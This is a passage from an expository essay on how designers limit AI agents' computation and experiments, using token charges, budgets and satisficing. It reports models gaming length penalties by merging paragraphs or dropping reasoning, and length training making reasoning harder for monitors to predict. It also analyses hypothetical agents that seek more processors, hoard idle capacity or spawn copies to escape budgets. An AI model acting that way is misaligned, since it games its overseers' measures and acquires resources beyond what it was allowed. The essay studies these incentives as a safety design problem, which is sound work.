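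value of computation = expected value of the decision after computing − value of the best decision now − cost of computing

The cost is usually time or energy. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose an agent must choose between two procedures, and a success is worth 1. Procedure A works half the time. Procedure B has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The agent can simulate B before choosing. Each simulation has the same chance of success as B itself and deducts 0.05 from the agent's payoff. This is a simple case of a model that Hay, Russell and colleagues analyse in *Selecting Computations* (2014).

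1. Without a simulation, the agent expects either procedure to succeed half the time, so its decision is worth 0.5.
2. If one simulation succeeds, the agent's estimate for B rises to 2/3 and it chooses B. If the simulation fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it chooses A. The decision is then worth ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.583 on average.
3. The first simulation therefore adds 0.083 and costs 0.05, so it is worth running.
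4. An agent that knew B's success rate exactly would have a decision worth 0.625 on average. All further simulations together can add at most 0.042, which is less than the cost of one, so the agent should stop.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the price of a computation. The reasoning is the same as for the H/c limit on experiments. Here perfect information is worth 0.125, so the limit is 2.5 simulations at a price of 0.05 and 125 at a price of 0.001.

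For this example they also prove that the actual number of simulations is at most 1/(4c) − 3, where c is the price of each one. The limit is 2 simulations at a price of 0.05, 22 at 0.01 and 247 at 0.001. In other problems an unlucky run can exceed any fixed number, as it can when testing the pipe.

### Looking only one step ahead

Many programs take a shortcut and check only whether one more computation is worth the resources it uses. This rule tends to make them stop too early, as it does with experiments. Hay and colleagues explain that changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

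Suppose the price is 0.01 and the first simulation of B has succeeded. A second success would raise the agent's estimate from 2/3 to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. Even after a failure, A would be no better than B, so the second simulation by itself can't improve the decision. An agent that looks only one step ahead values it at zero and stops.

Two failures in a row, however, would lower the estimate to 2/5 and make switching to A worthwhile. If the agent runs a second simulation, and a third only if the second fails, its average gain is 0.0167 and its average charge is 0.0133, so it should continue.

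Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step shortcut recommends another computation, the best policy does too, so the shortcut may stop too early but never too late. In their tests with 25 possible actions, the one-step agent soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so lowering the charge per simulation helped it little. An agent that considered the effect of running many simulations, one action at a time, did much better.

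Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello nevertheless soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. The assumption can save computation, but partly because it makes the agent underestimate what further computation would achieve. Designers who rely on that mistake to restrain an agent will lose the restraint when they improve the agent's planning.

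### Deciding how long to think

The model above charges the agent for simulations but not for working out whether to run them. The agent can find the best rule by working backwards through every combination of simulated successes and failures it might reach. At a price of 0.01, it must consider 276 combinations to control at most 22 simulations. At 0.001, it must consider 30,876 combinations to control at most 247. If the agent is also charged for this planning, it has to decide whether the planning is worthwhile, which takes more computation.

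*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes this regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. In the smallest, a person decides how much to save for retirement. The next adds the choice of how to deliberate about saving, and the one after that adds ways of choosing how to deliberate. The series has no obvious last problem. The practical danger for designers is charging for thinking at one level but not at the level above.

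### How to end the regress

Designers can do the planning once, before the agent runs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in the same environment. Any reasoning about reasoning happens inside the program and takes up running time, so the agent doesn't have to justify each thought with another one. In the example, designers could calculate the stopping rule in advance and store it as a table, so the agent would only have to look up whether to continue.

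Finding the best program is hard in general, although Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with a mail-sorting facility. The greater difficulty is that the definition takes the machine as given, so it provides no basis for judging how large the machine should be. If a faster machine is for sale in the environment, the best program may be one that buys it. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker, asymptotic version, which generalises optimality in complexity theory. Like that theory, it ignores constant factors, so a program can qualify even if it needs a machine ten times as fast to match the best one.

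Resource rationality is a closely related idea from the study of human thought. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, explains it as choosing the algorithm that best balances expected utility against the computation required. Suppose somebody is deciding whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagine five, drawing each according to its true probability, they have a 40% chance of never thinking of the bullet. Imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how good or bad they are exaggerates the chance of disaster, but it leads to a sensible decision after very few samples.

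A resource-rational agent can therefore think less by thinking about the right things. But the amount of thinking still depends on how much the agent is charged for it. The theory also normally treats the available resources as fixed. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that one could modify people's resources, for example by teaching them calculus, Griffiths agreed that new computations can lead to new strategies. An agent that can buy processors can likewise expand its resources, and the theory gives it no reason not to if the benefit exceeds the cost.

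Other writers try to end the regress by accepting a decision that is good enough. Thorstad replies that the agent must still choose what counts as good enough, in what order to examine its options and when to revise its standard, and each choice may take deliberation. Thorstad instead treats each level of deliberation as a separate problem with its own best answer, so the agent doesn't have to solve the whole series at once. At a high enough level, the best answer may be to do nothing, because "twelfth-order deliberation would be too costly and unreliable".

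Charging for computation seems a good answer to the paradox, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. The agent stops at a particular level because going further takes too many resources and is prone to error, so it would have reason to go further if computation took fewer resources and were more reliable.

Thorstad's separation of levels helps designers judge a limit once they have set one. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad considers the answer irrational, but not necessarily the mental control that allowed it, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Similarly, an agent with a sensible limit on thinking will sometimes make a bad decision that more thought would have prevented, so one such decision is weak evidence that the limit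 is too tight.

### Charging reasoning models for tokens

Developers already penalize computation when they train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the token count is a convenient measure of how much computation an answer takes.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), by De Sabbata and colleagues, applies Russell and Wefald's theory directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward as

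log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − price × number of tokens

This formula suits an epistemic objective because it uses the same logarithmic score as EIG, so the penalty per token is in nats. At 0.001 nats per token, raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90% is worth up to 2,197 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 90% to 99% is worth only 95. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, the trained models reasoned briefly about easier problems and longer about harder ones. One weakness is that the reward also rises if a model gets worse at answering without reasoning.

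#### How much computation a charge saves

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, penalized a small open model for paragraphs instead of tokens, on the theory that each paragraph is roughly one step of reasoning. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.01 for each paragraph beyond the number in its shortest right answer to the same question. They also trained a version with a penalty per token.

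| Test | Original model | Charged per paragraph | Charged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 53.3%, 14,839 tokens | 50.0%, 4,502 tokens | 40.0%, 3,165 tokens |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 52.0%, 8,195 tokens | 51.5%, 3,925 tokens | 48.0%, 3,021 tokens |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics problems) | 91.8%, 4,053 tokens | 92.0%, 1,353 tokens | 64.2%, 598 tokens |
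| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 85.6%, 508 tokens | 89.0%, 344 tokens | 66.6%, 92 tokens |

On the AIME test, which has only 30 problems, the charge per paragraph lowered the score by one problem and cut token use by 70%. Much of the original reasoning evidently did little for accuracy. The comparison makes the charge look slightly better than it is, because ordinary training on the same problems also improved the model on several tests.

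#### How models got around the charge

The model also learned to merge several steps into one long paragraph, which lowered the charge without saving computation. Wu and colleagues responded by ending training once the answers stopped getting shorter. When the charge was raised tenfold, to 0.1 per paragraph, the model learned to merge paragraphs early on, and its final answers were longer. Raising the charge on a proxy for computation, such as the number of paragraphs, can therefore increase the computation used.

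Charging for tokens avoids that trick but causes a different failure. Wu and colleagues trained a model with an earlier method, ShorterBetter, which treats the length of the shortest right answer as ideal. Accuracy levelled off within 200 training steps, but the reasoning kept shrinking until none was left, and accuracy then fell, which they call hacking. A badly chosen target may be part of the cause, since the shortest right answer can be a lucky guess. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly says that a model generating search queries may reason briefly because the request is obvious, or because it guessed a popular query without using the input.

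*HMPO* (2026) proposes multiplying the reward for accuracy by the reward for brevity, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. This removes the incentive to give short, wrong answers, but a lucky guess still earns the full reward.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) objects that a fixed price per token makes a model stop reasoning before its accuracy has levelled off. But any positive price should do that, since the best point to stop is where the value of another token equals its price. The paper instead rewards extra tokens early in training and penalises them once accuracy is stable. That may produce a better model, but it uses more computation in the early stages.

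#### Caps, targets and comparisons

Designers can also limit length without a fixed penalty per token. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to keep to a length stated in its instructions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others on three small models.

- **A cap** cuts off each answer at a fixed number of tokens during training. An answer that is already under the cap gains nothing by getting shorter.
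- **A target** reduces the reward for answers that are either longer or shorter than the stated length. A model can therefore lose reward by finishing an easy question early, and *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns that it may fill the remaining space with repetition.
- **A comparison** rewards a right answer according to where its length falls between the model's shortest and longest answers to the same question. If those answers range from 100 to 103 tokens, the shortest gains as much over the longest as if they ranged from 100 to 10,000. The pressure to shorten therefore doesn't fade as the answers get shorter.

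The training shortened the models' reasoning by about 29% to 75%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested how well an observer who read the reasoning could predict the model's answers to similar questions. In 11 of 15 cases, the reasoning helped the observer significantly less than it had before the training.

This happened mainly because the models answered less consistently. One model predicted from patients' records whether they had diabetes. Before it was trained to follow stated lengths, its repeated answers to the same question agreed 99.4% of the time. After the training, when it was instructed to think for 1,000 tokens, they agreed 83.5% of the time. However, the comparison method shortened one model's reasoning by 65% and made it slightly more useful to the observer. The reasoning also continued to reveal most outside influences on an answer, such as a user's stated opinion, except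 when the training had compressed it very heavily. A limit on computation can therefore make a model harder for its supervisors to predict.

### Using less computation and wanting less

None of these models could obtain more computing power, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether charging for tokens would stop an agent from seeking more, though the theory suggests it wouldn't.

In the example of the two procedures, an agent charged 0.05 per simulation runs one and expects a net gain of 0.033. If a faster processor lowered the charge to 0.01, the agent could expect a net gain of at least 0.077. Over a thousand such decisions, the processor would be worth about 43 extra successes. The agent therefore has a strong reason to acquire more computation, even though it uses very little on each decision.

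This incentive is particularly strong when the price represents time, as in much of the work on metareasoning, because faster hardware reduces the charge for every computation. Designers could charge for each operation instead, so that faster hardware alone would not reduce the total. A charge per token is less reliable, because a larger model performs more operations to produce each token. An agent charged only for tokens has a reason to switch to a larger model if it would get better answers in the same number of tokens.

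All these charges apply only when the agent uses computing power. An agent could therefore collect idle processors without being charged and keep them in case the charge for using them fell. To discourage this, designers would have to charge for the capacity itself or deny the agent any way of obtaining it.

The agent may also use what it saves on one task for another. Hay and colleagues tested a program for the board game Go that stopped simulating when further simulation no longer seemed worthwhile. The program kept its unused simulations for later moves, so stopping early did not reduce the total it was allowed to use. It won 64% of its games against a standard program when each had 10,000 simulations per move. Similarly, the model that Wu and colleagues penalized for each paragraph needs only a third as many tokens for each MATH500 problem, so an agent with plenty of questions could answer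 three times as many with the same computation.

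## Fixed budgets in active learning

Designers who penalize an agent for using experiments or computation must decide how many nats each unit of a resource is worth. A fixed budget avoids that decision by limiting total use, regardless of how much the agent could still learn. In active learning, the budget is usually the number of labels the learner may request. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), most studies that use active learning to monitor wildlife run until the budget is used up or stop after a set number of rounds.

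### How a budget differs from a price

A budget still works when the agent's measure of information is wrong. An agent that counts noise as information will keep watching random pictures despite a penalty of 0.1 nats per look, but a budget of 100 looks stops it. A budget also works for questions that the designers didn't foresee. For example, a budget of 50 experiments stops an agent that could otherwise keep measuring new Gaussian quantities forever under a constant penalty.

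The drawback of a fixed budget is that the agent gains nothing by leaving part of it unused. Suppose it may test the pipe, which is either copper or lead, up to ten times. If the first six readings all point to copper, a seventh test has an EIG of about three millionths of a nat. If 0.1 nats were deducted for each test, the agent would have stopped after two. With only a limit of ten tests, it runs all ten.

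A fixed budget can also allocate tests poorly. With exactly three tests for each pipe, the agent learns an average of 0.598 nats per pipe. If it runs only tests expected to yield at least 0.1 nats, it stops when one metal leads by two readings, and learns 0.627 nats per pipe from an average of 2.4 tests. It learns more with fewer tests because it stops early on clear cases and keeps testing when the readings conflict.

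### Turning a budget into a price

Let I(x) be the expected information from a plan x, C(x) the resources it uses, and B the budget. Instead of maximising I(x) subject to C(x) ≤ B, the agent can maximise

I(x) − λ C(x)

and adjust λ until the plan uses exactly B. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It measures how much information one more unit of budget would add, so it works as an implied price.

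For the Gaussian quantity with a budget of 50 experiments, λ is 81/(2(1 + 81 × 50)), or 0.01 nats. An agent with that budget therefore runs as many experiments as an agent whose objective subtracts 0.01 nats for each one. If the budget rises to 500, λ falls to 0.001 nats.

A plan that maximizes information minus a fixed penalty per unit of resource also yields the most information possible within a budget equal to the resources it uses. Any plan that yielded more information within that budget would have scored higher under the same penalty.

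When each added unit yields more information than the last, a budget can lead to a choice that no price would. Suppose the owner is already 70% sure that the pipe is copper, and each ten points of test accuracy above 50% uses one unit. With a budget of three units, the best choice is an 80% accurate test, which yields 0.164 nats. No price leads to that choice. Below 0.122 nats per unit, the owner prefers the perfect test, which uses five units and yields 0.611 nats. Above that price, the owner prefers no test.

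The agent could run the perfect test with a probability of 60%. On average, it would then use three units and learn 0.367 nats. It would keep to the budget only on average, because each time it would use either five units or none.

Meeting the budget on average is good enough when the agent has many similar questions. With 100 pipes and a shared budget of 244 tests, the agent can stop testing each pipe once one result leads by two readings, which uses roughly the whole budget. Any penalty between 0.043 and 0.180 nats per test gives the same stopping rule, so the budget and the penalty lead to nearly the same plan.

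*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) solves the problem of combining cheap and expensive ratings to minimize evaluation error within a fixed budget. Under the best policy, the evaluator buys an expensive rating for an item with a probability that depends on how much the two ratings are likely to differ. The policy's threshold depends on the properties of the ratings and their relative costs. Depending on the cost ratio, the best mixture can consist almost entirely of cheap ratings or almost entirely of expensive ones.

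### Planning how to spend a budget

*Budgeted Learning of Naïve-Bayes Classifiers* (Lizotte, Madani and Greiner, 2012; first presented in 2003) starts with a project that has $2 million to build a program that tells subtypes of cancer apart. The researchers know each patient's subtype but have to buy the results of diagnostic tests. At each step, they choose a test and the subtype of the patient to run it on. The learner is rewarded for the accuracy of the finished classifier only once it has spent the budget, so it has no reason to spend less.

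Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Lizotte and colleagues therefore compared simpler rules.

- **Round-robin** buys each kind of test in turn.
- **Biased robin** keeps buying one kind of test for as long as the results improve the classifier.
- **Greedy selection** buys the test that promises the largest immediate improvement.
- **Single-feature lookahead** imagines spending the whole remaining budget on one kind of test for one subtype. It finds the best such plan, buys a single test, and then repeats the calculation.

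When all ten kinds of test in a simulation were at least somewhat informative, the rules did about equally well. When only one was informative, lookahead and biased robin needed about half as many purchases as round-robin to reach the same error. In a task of telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, lookahead bought the most informative feature an average of 75 times out of 300 purchases, and an uninformative one only twice.

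The size of the budget also changed how the learner behaved from the start. With lookahead, a learner with a total budget of 50 purchases did better after 50 purchases than a learner with a budget of 300 had done by the same point. Designers who give a learner a large budget and then cut it can therefore get worse results than if they had initially set the smaller budget.

Lizotte and colleagues mention, as future work, a "soft" budget in which purchases become more expensive after the learner has spent the initial amount. That would give the learner some reason to stop but let it continue when the next result was valuable enough.

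### How good is greedy selection?

If every experiment uses the same share of the budget, an agent can keep choosing the one that adds the most information. In 1978, George Nemhauser and colleagues proved that this greedy rule obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most information that any set of the same number of experiments could yield. The proof assumes that extra experiments never reduce the total information and that returns diminish (submodularity).

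1. Suppose the budget is k experiments. Call the difference between the best possible total and the agent's current total the gap.
2. Adding all k experiments from the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well.
3. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e, or 37%.

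*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) explains that the guarantee weakens to 1 − e^(−γ) when returns only roughly diminish. γ is 1 when returns fully diminish and smaller when experiments are worth more together than separately. At γ = 0.5, the guarantee is 39%. For the two coin flips that reveal something only as a pair, γ is zero, so there is no guarantee.

The theorem concerns a list of experiments that the agent fixes in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends it to agents that choose each experiment after seeing earlier results. The extension requires that an experiment's expected gain never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. An adaptive greedy agent then obtains on average at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan would.

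A greedy agent with a budget of ℓ experiments obtains at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of what the best planner could obtain with k. With twice the planner's budget, the greedy agent obtains at least 86%, and with three times the budget, at least 95%. An agent can therefore make up for poor planning with a larger budget, so limiting its planning gives it more reason to want one.

Active learning without noise meets the condition if the agent's gain is the total prior probability of the hypotheses that the labels have ruled out. Suppose 1,023 rock samples are ordered by depth, and every sample below some unknown depth contains a certain mineral. There are 1,024 possible boundaries. An agent that always tests the middle sample in the remaining range finds the right boundary with ten labels, which imply the other 1,013 labels.

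If gain is measured as the fall in entropy, noisy tests of the pipe don't meet the condition, because a reading that contradicts the first one makes the next test more informative. Golovin and Krause point out that a substitute measure sometimes meets the condition when information gain does not. They also say that their framework does not directly cover choices that change the underlying state. An agent that learns by changing its surroundings may therefore have no such guarantee.

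### When experiments have unequal costs

Suppose the agent has 1,000 hours and a choice of two experiments. A quick check takes 1 hour and yields 0.02 nats of information. A full study takes all 1,000 hours and yields 10 nats.

An agent that ranks experiments by information per hour chooses the check, because it yields 0.02 nats per hour and the study yields 0.01. The agent then has 999 hours left, too few for the study, so it learns 0.2% of what it could have. If the check took a hundredth of an hour and yielded 0.0002 nats, the agent would learn only 0.002%, and shorter checks with the same yield per hour would make this fraction arbitrarily small.

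Ignoring the resources each experiment uses is no better, because the agent might then use its whole budget on one experiment that yields 0.4 nats when it could have run a hundred smaller ones that yield 0.39 nats each.

The standard fix is to use either the greedy set or the best single experiment that fits the budget, whichever yields more information. Suppose the agent chooses experiments by information per hour until it reaches one that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. With that one included, the set would exceed the budget but yield at least 63% of the best possible total. Because returns diminish, either the experiments already chosen or the one that didn't fit must yield at least half of that, or about 32%.

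The true guarantee is higher. Researchers had placed it between 42.7% and 42.945%, and *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proved that it is 42.944%. In the worst case, the best plan contains two large experiments that each take about 46% of the budget. Many small experiments give some of the same information and look slightly better per hour, so the agent keeps choosing them until neither large one fits. It then stops with almost half its budget unused, because every experiment that would still add information is too large.

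| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best possible total |
|---|---|
| Information per unit of cost alone | 0% |
| The same, stopping at the first experiment that doesn't fit, compared with the best single experiment | 35.8% |
| The same, but skipping experiments that don't fit | 42.9% |
| Also trying the best single addition at every stage of the greedy list | 50% |
| Starting from every affordable set of up to three experiments | 63.2% |

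These are worst cases. Baliga and colleagues show that if no experiment takes more than a tenth of the budget, choosing by gain per unit of cost guarantees 59% without any change to the rule. Designers can therefore help an agent use a small budget much better by dividing large experiments into smaller ones.

Golovin and Krause keep the 63% guarantee in a different way when experiments use different amounts of the budget. They require the agent to stay within the budget only on average. If an experiment needs more than the remaining budget, the agent runs it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by the amount the experiment needs. In the example, the agent would run the quick check and then have a 99.9% chance of running the full study, so it would nearly always use 1,001 hours. An overrun of one hour hardly matters, but an agent with one hour left would also have a 0.1%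 chance of starting a 1,000-hour study. A designer who needs a strict limit can't rely on this version of the theorem.

### Several budgets at once

An agent with a single budget has an incentive to use more of the resources that budget doesn't count. Designers can respond by setting separate budgets for samples, computing time and energy. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies a learner with several such budgets. A bandit problem is like choosing between slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. In this version, each choice, or arm, yields a reward and uses some amount of each resource. The process stops when the learner exceeds any budget.

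The best policy may mix arms. Suppose there are five arms that each give a reward of 1 per round, and each uses one unit of a different resource. With 100 units of each resource, a learner that always picks the same arm gets a total reward of 100, while one that rotates among all five gets 500. Separate budgets stop the learner from overusing any one resource, but also give it a reason to use all of them.

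One of their two algorithms keeps a price for each resource and adjusts the prices as the learner uses the resources. In each round, the learner picks the arm with the best ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost at those prices. The estimates lean towards optimism, so the learner tries arms it knows little about. The algorithm works out the right prices from the budgets, so the designers don't have to know them beforehand.

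Learning about the arms uses resources that the learner could have spent on the best mixture. With m arms and a smallest budget of B, the share of the reward lost because of the budgets is about √(m/B), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten arms, that is 10% with a budget of 1,000 and 1% with a budget of 100,000. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

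Their guarantee does not carry over directly to an agent that values only knowledge. They assume that an arm's average reward stays the same, whereas an agent usually learns less each time it repeats an experiment. But the guarantee hardly changes if designers forbid any action that might exceed a budget, instead of stopping the process after an action exceeds it, so a strict limit need not make the learner much worse.

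### What a label really costs

Many active learning studies count labels as though each took the same effort. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) lists this as a standard assumption and cites 2008 work by Burr Settles and colleagues that challenged it by modelling how annotation effort varies. When effort varies, a learner with a limited budget has to predict how much effort a label will take before requesting it.

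Haertel, Ringger and colleagues measured savings in hours instead of labels in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (2008). The task was to mark the grammatical category of each word in a standard collection of English text. By their model of annotation time, active learning reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer hours than choosing text at random.

The same number of labels can take very different amounts of an expert's time. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* notes that an expert can confirm a clear animal call in seconds, while an ambiguous call or a partly hidden animal may need extensive analysis. A thousand labels take under 3 hours at 10 seconds each, but about 83 hours at 5 minutes each. Active learners often select examples they classify with low confidence, and experts may find those hard too, so a budget counted in labels can lead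 a learner to choose the examples that take longest to label. Researchers rarely notice this in tests, because they usually run the learner on data that experts have already labelled.

Newer methods take the cost of each label into account. Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025) tested two such methods in *ConBatch-BAL*, on the task of predicting buildings' energy efficiency or type from aerial photographs. One method spreads the budget across each batch of purchases, and the other buys the top-ranked image that the remaining budget allows. They report that both methods can reduce the cost of acquiring data and sometimes did better than methods with no budget constraint.

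How much such methods help seems to depend on who sets the prices. In *QueryMarket* (2026), a learner buys labels from sellers who charge different prices, but only when a label looks useful enough for the remaining budget. The method worked particularly well when prices were based on what sellers would accept. In solar power forecasting, it also gave a better long-run balance of error and cost when prices were based on what the buyer would pay.

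### Stopping before the budget runs out

A stopping criterion can leave part of the budget unspent. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes rules that stop the learner when its accuracy on a separate validation set improves by less than some threshold, when its predictions stop changing, or when its uncertainty is low enough. The survey adds that these rules assume every label costs the same.

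It is hard to say how reliable they are, since few wildlife studies even report using one, and each has an obvious weakness.

Checking accuracy takes labels too. With 200 validation labels, an improvement of one percentage point is a net change of only two answers, which chance can easily produce or hide. At 90% accuracy, measuring a classifier's accuracy with a standard error of half a point takes 3,600 labels, which may be more than the learner would have used for training. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* describes one proposal that avoids the need for validation labels by stopping when the error on the training data falls to a fixed fraction of its starting value. But a flexible model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new examples.

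Stopping rules based on uncertainty fail when the model is wrong. An agent that fits a straight line to a curve becomes very sure of a false value, so it would stop too early. Stopping when predictions no longer change can also be a mistake, because the learner may be about to improve sharply if the next few results are useful only together.

Even a reliable stopping criterion saves resources only if something prevents the agent from using them elsewhere. An agent with a budget of 1,000 labels that stops labelling birdsong after 600 can use the other 400 to learn about frogs.

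### What a budget leaves open

Designers can easily leave a resource out of the budget, and *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) identifies such an omission in earlier theory. An active learner needs some labelled data to train a first classifier before it can judge which examples are informative. Earlier analyses left those labels out of the budget, so they couldn't fully account for the resources that selection uses. If the whole budget is 1,000 labels and the first classifier needs 300, the learner can choose only 700.

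Helpers raise a similar problem. If an agent with a budget of 50 experiments can start ten copies of itself, each with its own budget of 50, it can use another 500 experiments. Designers can prevent this by counting everything the agent sets in motion against one shared budget. It is harder to decide what to count when the agent persuades an independent laboratory to run an experiment, especially if the laboratory might have run it anyway.

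Many budgets also renew. An agent with 50 experiments a month has no limit on its lifetime total. If unused experiments expire, it has a reason to use them up before the month ends. If they carry over, it can save them for one large project. If next month's budget depends on this month's use, it has a reason to run experiments it doesn't need. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) studies budgets that can refill as well as run down. Its method raises the penalty on using a resource when use exceeds an allowed average rate, which restrains the rate but not the total.

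The agent may also be able to influence the budget. With the Gaussian quantity, it would gain about 0.35 nats from each doubling of the budget. The incentive to increase it can be much stronger when experiments come in large units. An agent with 999 hours and a study that takes 1,000 would gain nearly 10 nats from one more hour.

Designers can remove most of this incentive by combining a budget with a penalty for each experiment. Suppose the agent may run at most 50 experiments on the Gaussian quantity and is penalized 0.02 nats for each. It then wants to run only 25, so it gains nothing from a larger budget. It would still gain from removing the penalty, but the budget limits that gain to 0.85 nats, whereas without a budget the gain would have no limit. The combination fails if the agent can change both the penalty and the budget.

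## Learning only enough, and the pull towards certainty

A budget limits what an agent may use, but most agents with a budget would still gain from a larger one. Designers could instead give the agent a goal it can finish. In 1956 Herbert Simon used the name "satisficing" for seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, quote Simon's remark that people can look for "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or for "satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world".

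An information-seeking agent might therefore learn only enough to make a good decision, or only enough to be nearly sure of an answer.

### The most a decision can justify

For any decision, an experiment's value of information can't exceed the value of perfect information, which is what the decision maker would gain by being told the truth. After an experiment, the decision maker has to choose an action based on its result, while someone who knew the truth could always choose the best action and so would never do worse.

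For example, suppose a company can launch a product that will earn θ thousand dollars, or drop it and earn nothing. Let θ be the Gaussian quantity from earlier, with a mean of zero and a variance of 9, and let each market survey return 3θ plus noise. Without a survey, the company expects to earn nothing whether it launches the product or drops it. If it knew θ, it would launch only when θ was positive, and would expect to earn 3/√(2π) thousand dollars, or about $1,197.

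| Surveys | Information (nats) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | $1,189.51 |
| 10 | 3.35 | $1,196.09 |
| 5,989,695 | 10.00 | $1,196.83 |
| Perfect knowledge of θ | No limit | $1,196.83 |

After one survey, all further surveys together are worth at most $7.32 to the company. But an agent that values knowledge for its own sake would still have most of its learning ahead, since it could gain another 7.8 nats from the next 6 million surveys.

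Tying an agent's curiosity to a decision therefore limits the resources it will use, but the limit rises in proportion to what the decision is worth. If the product earned θ billion dollars, the remaining surveys would be worth up to $7.32 million. An agent that keeps receiving new decisions also gets a new limit with each one.

### Settling for an arm that is nearly the best

Russo and Van Roy apply satisficing to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. In their simplest example, each arm has its own fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If there are K arms and the agent has tried t of them, the probability that it has found the best one is at most t/K. With infinitely many arms, it never finds the best one.

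An agent that will accept any arm within 0.05 of the top has a much easier task. Each new arm has a 5% chance of qualifying, so the search takes 20 tries on average, however many arms there are. Fewer than 1% of searches take more than 100 tries.

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. When there are infinitely many arms, some untried arm is always likely to be better than every tried one, so the algorithm never uses the same arm twice. Russo and Van Roy propose satisficing Thompson sampling, which instead picks each arm with the probability that it is the first acceptable one.

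They measure how much reward each method loses when a reward one step later counts for α times as much. With α = 0.9999, ordinary Thompson sampling loses 5,000, while the satisficing version can keep its loss to about 100 or less. With a tolerance of 0.01, the satisficing agent loses about 50 during its first 100 or so tries, because an average arm pays 0.5 less than the best one. It then settles on an arm that is on average 0.005 below the best, and loses another 50 over the remaining steps.

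The best tolerance depends on how patient the agent is. In this example it is √(1 − α), so if the agent cared about a future 100 times as long, it would choose a tolerance of 0.001 and try about 1,000 arms. A tolerance that the agent sets for its own benefit therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on exploration.

In simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, the satisficing agent's losses fell much faster in the early steps than those of ordinary Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy also simulated 400 arms that shared some features, as advertisements might share a celebrity or a colour scheme. Over the first 50 steps, the satisficing agent earned 1.21 per step on average, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing agent that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so the first agent gained much of its advantage by applying what it learned about one arm to others.

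### Fixed levels of "good enough"

Designers can also set a fixed reward level and ask the agent to stay at or above it. Failure is usually measured by the total shortfall, which adds up how far below the level each chosen arm's average reward was. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) explains that earlier researchers proved a limit on this shortfall for a world that doesn't change. If at least one arm is above the level, an agent can keep its expected total shortfall below a constant, no matter how long it runs.

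The level has to be reachable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) observes that if only the best arm meets the level, satisficing is the same as optimising. It is easy to set the level too high. Among 250 arms with rewards between 0 and 1, some arm will almost certainly be above 0.95, but there is a 78% chance that none is above 0.999.

In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) study satisficing under fixed resource budgets. One of their examples is a cloud operator who wants to answer at least 95% of requests within 100 milliseconds.

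1. It holds back part of each budget, because a run of bad luck could otherwise exhaust a resource early.
2. It runs an ordinary reward-maximising learner for a while and averages that learner's choices into a candidate policy, which may mix several arms.
3. It uses the candidate for as long as it remains confident that the reward is high enough and that the policy isn't using any resource too fast. Otherwise it starts another round.

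If a suitable policy exists, the expected total shortfall stays constant here too. If none exists, the algorithm does nearly as well as the ordinary learner. A business would want that, but someone hoping to restrain the agent would not, because it means a satisficer with an impossible target acts much like a maximiser.

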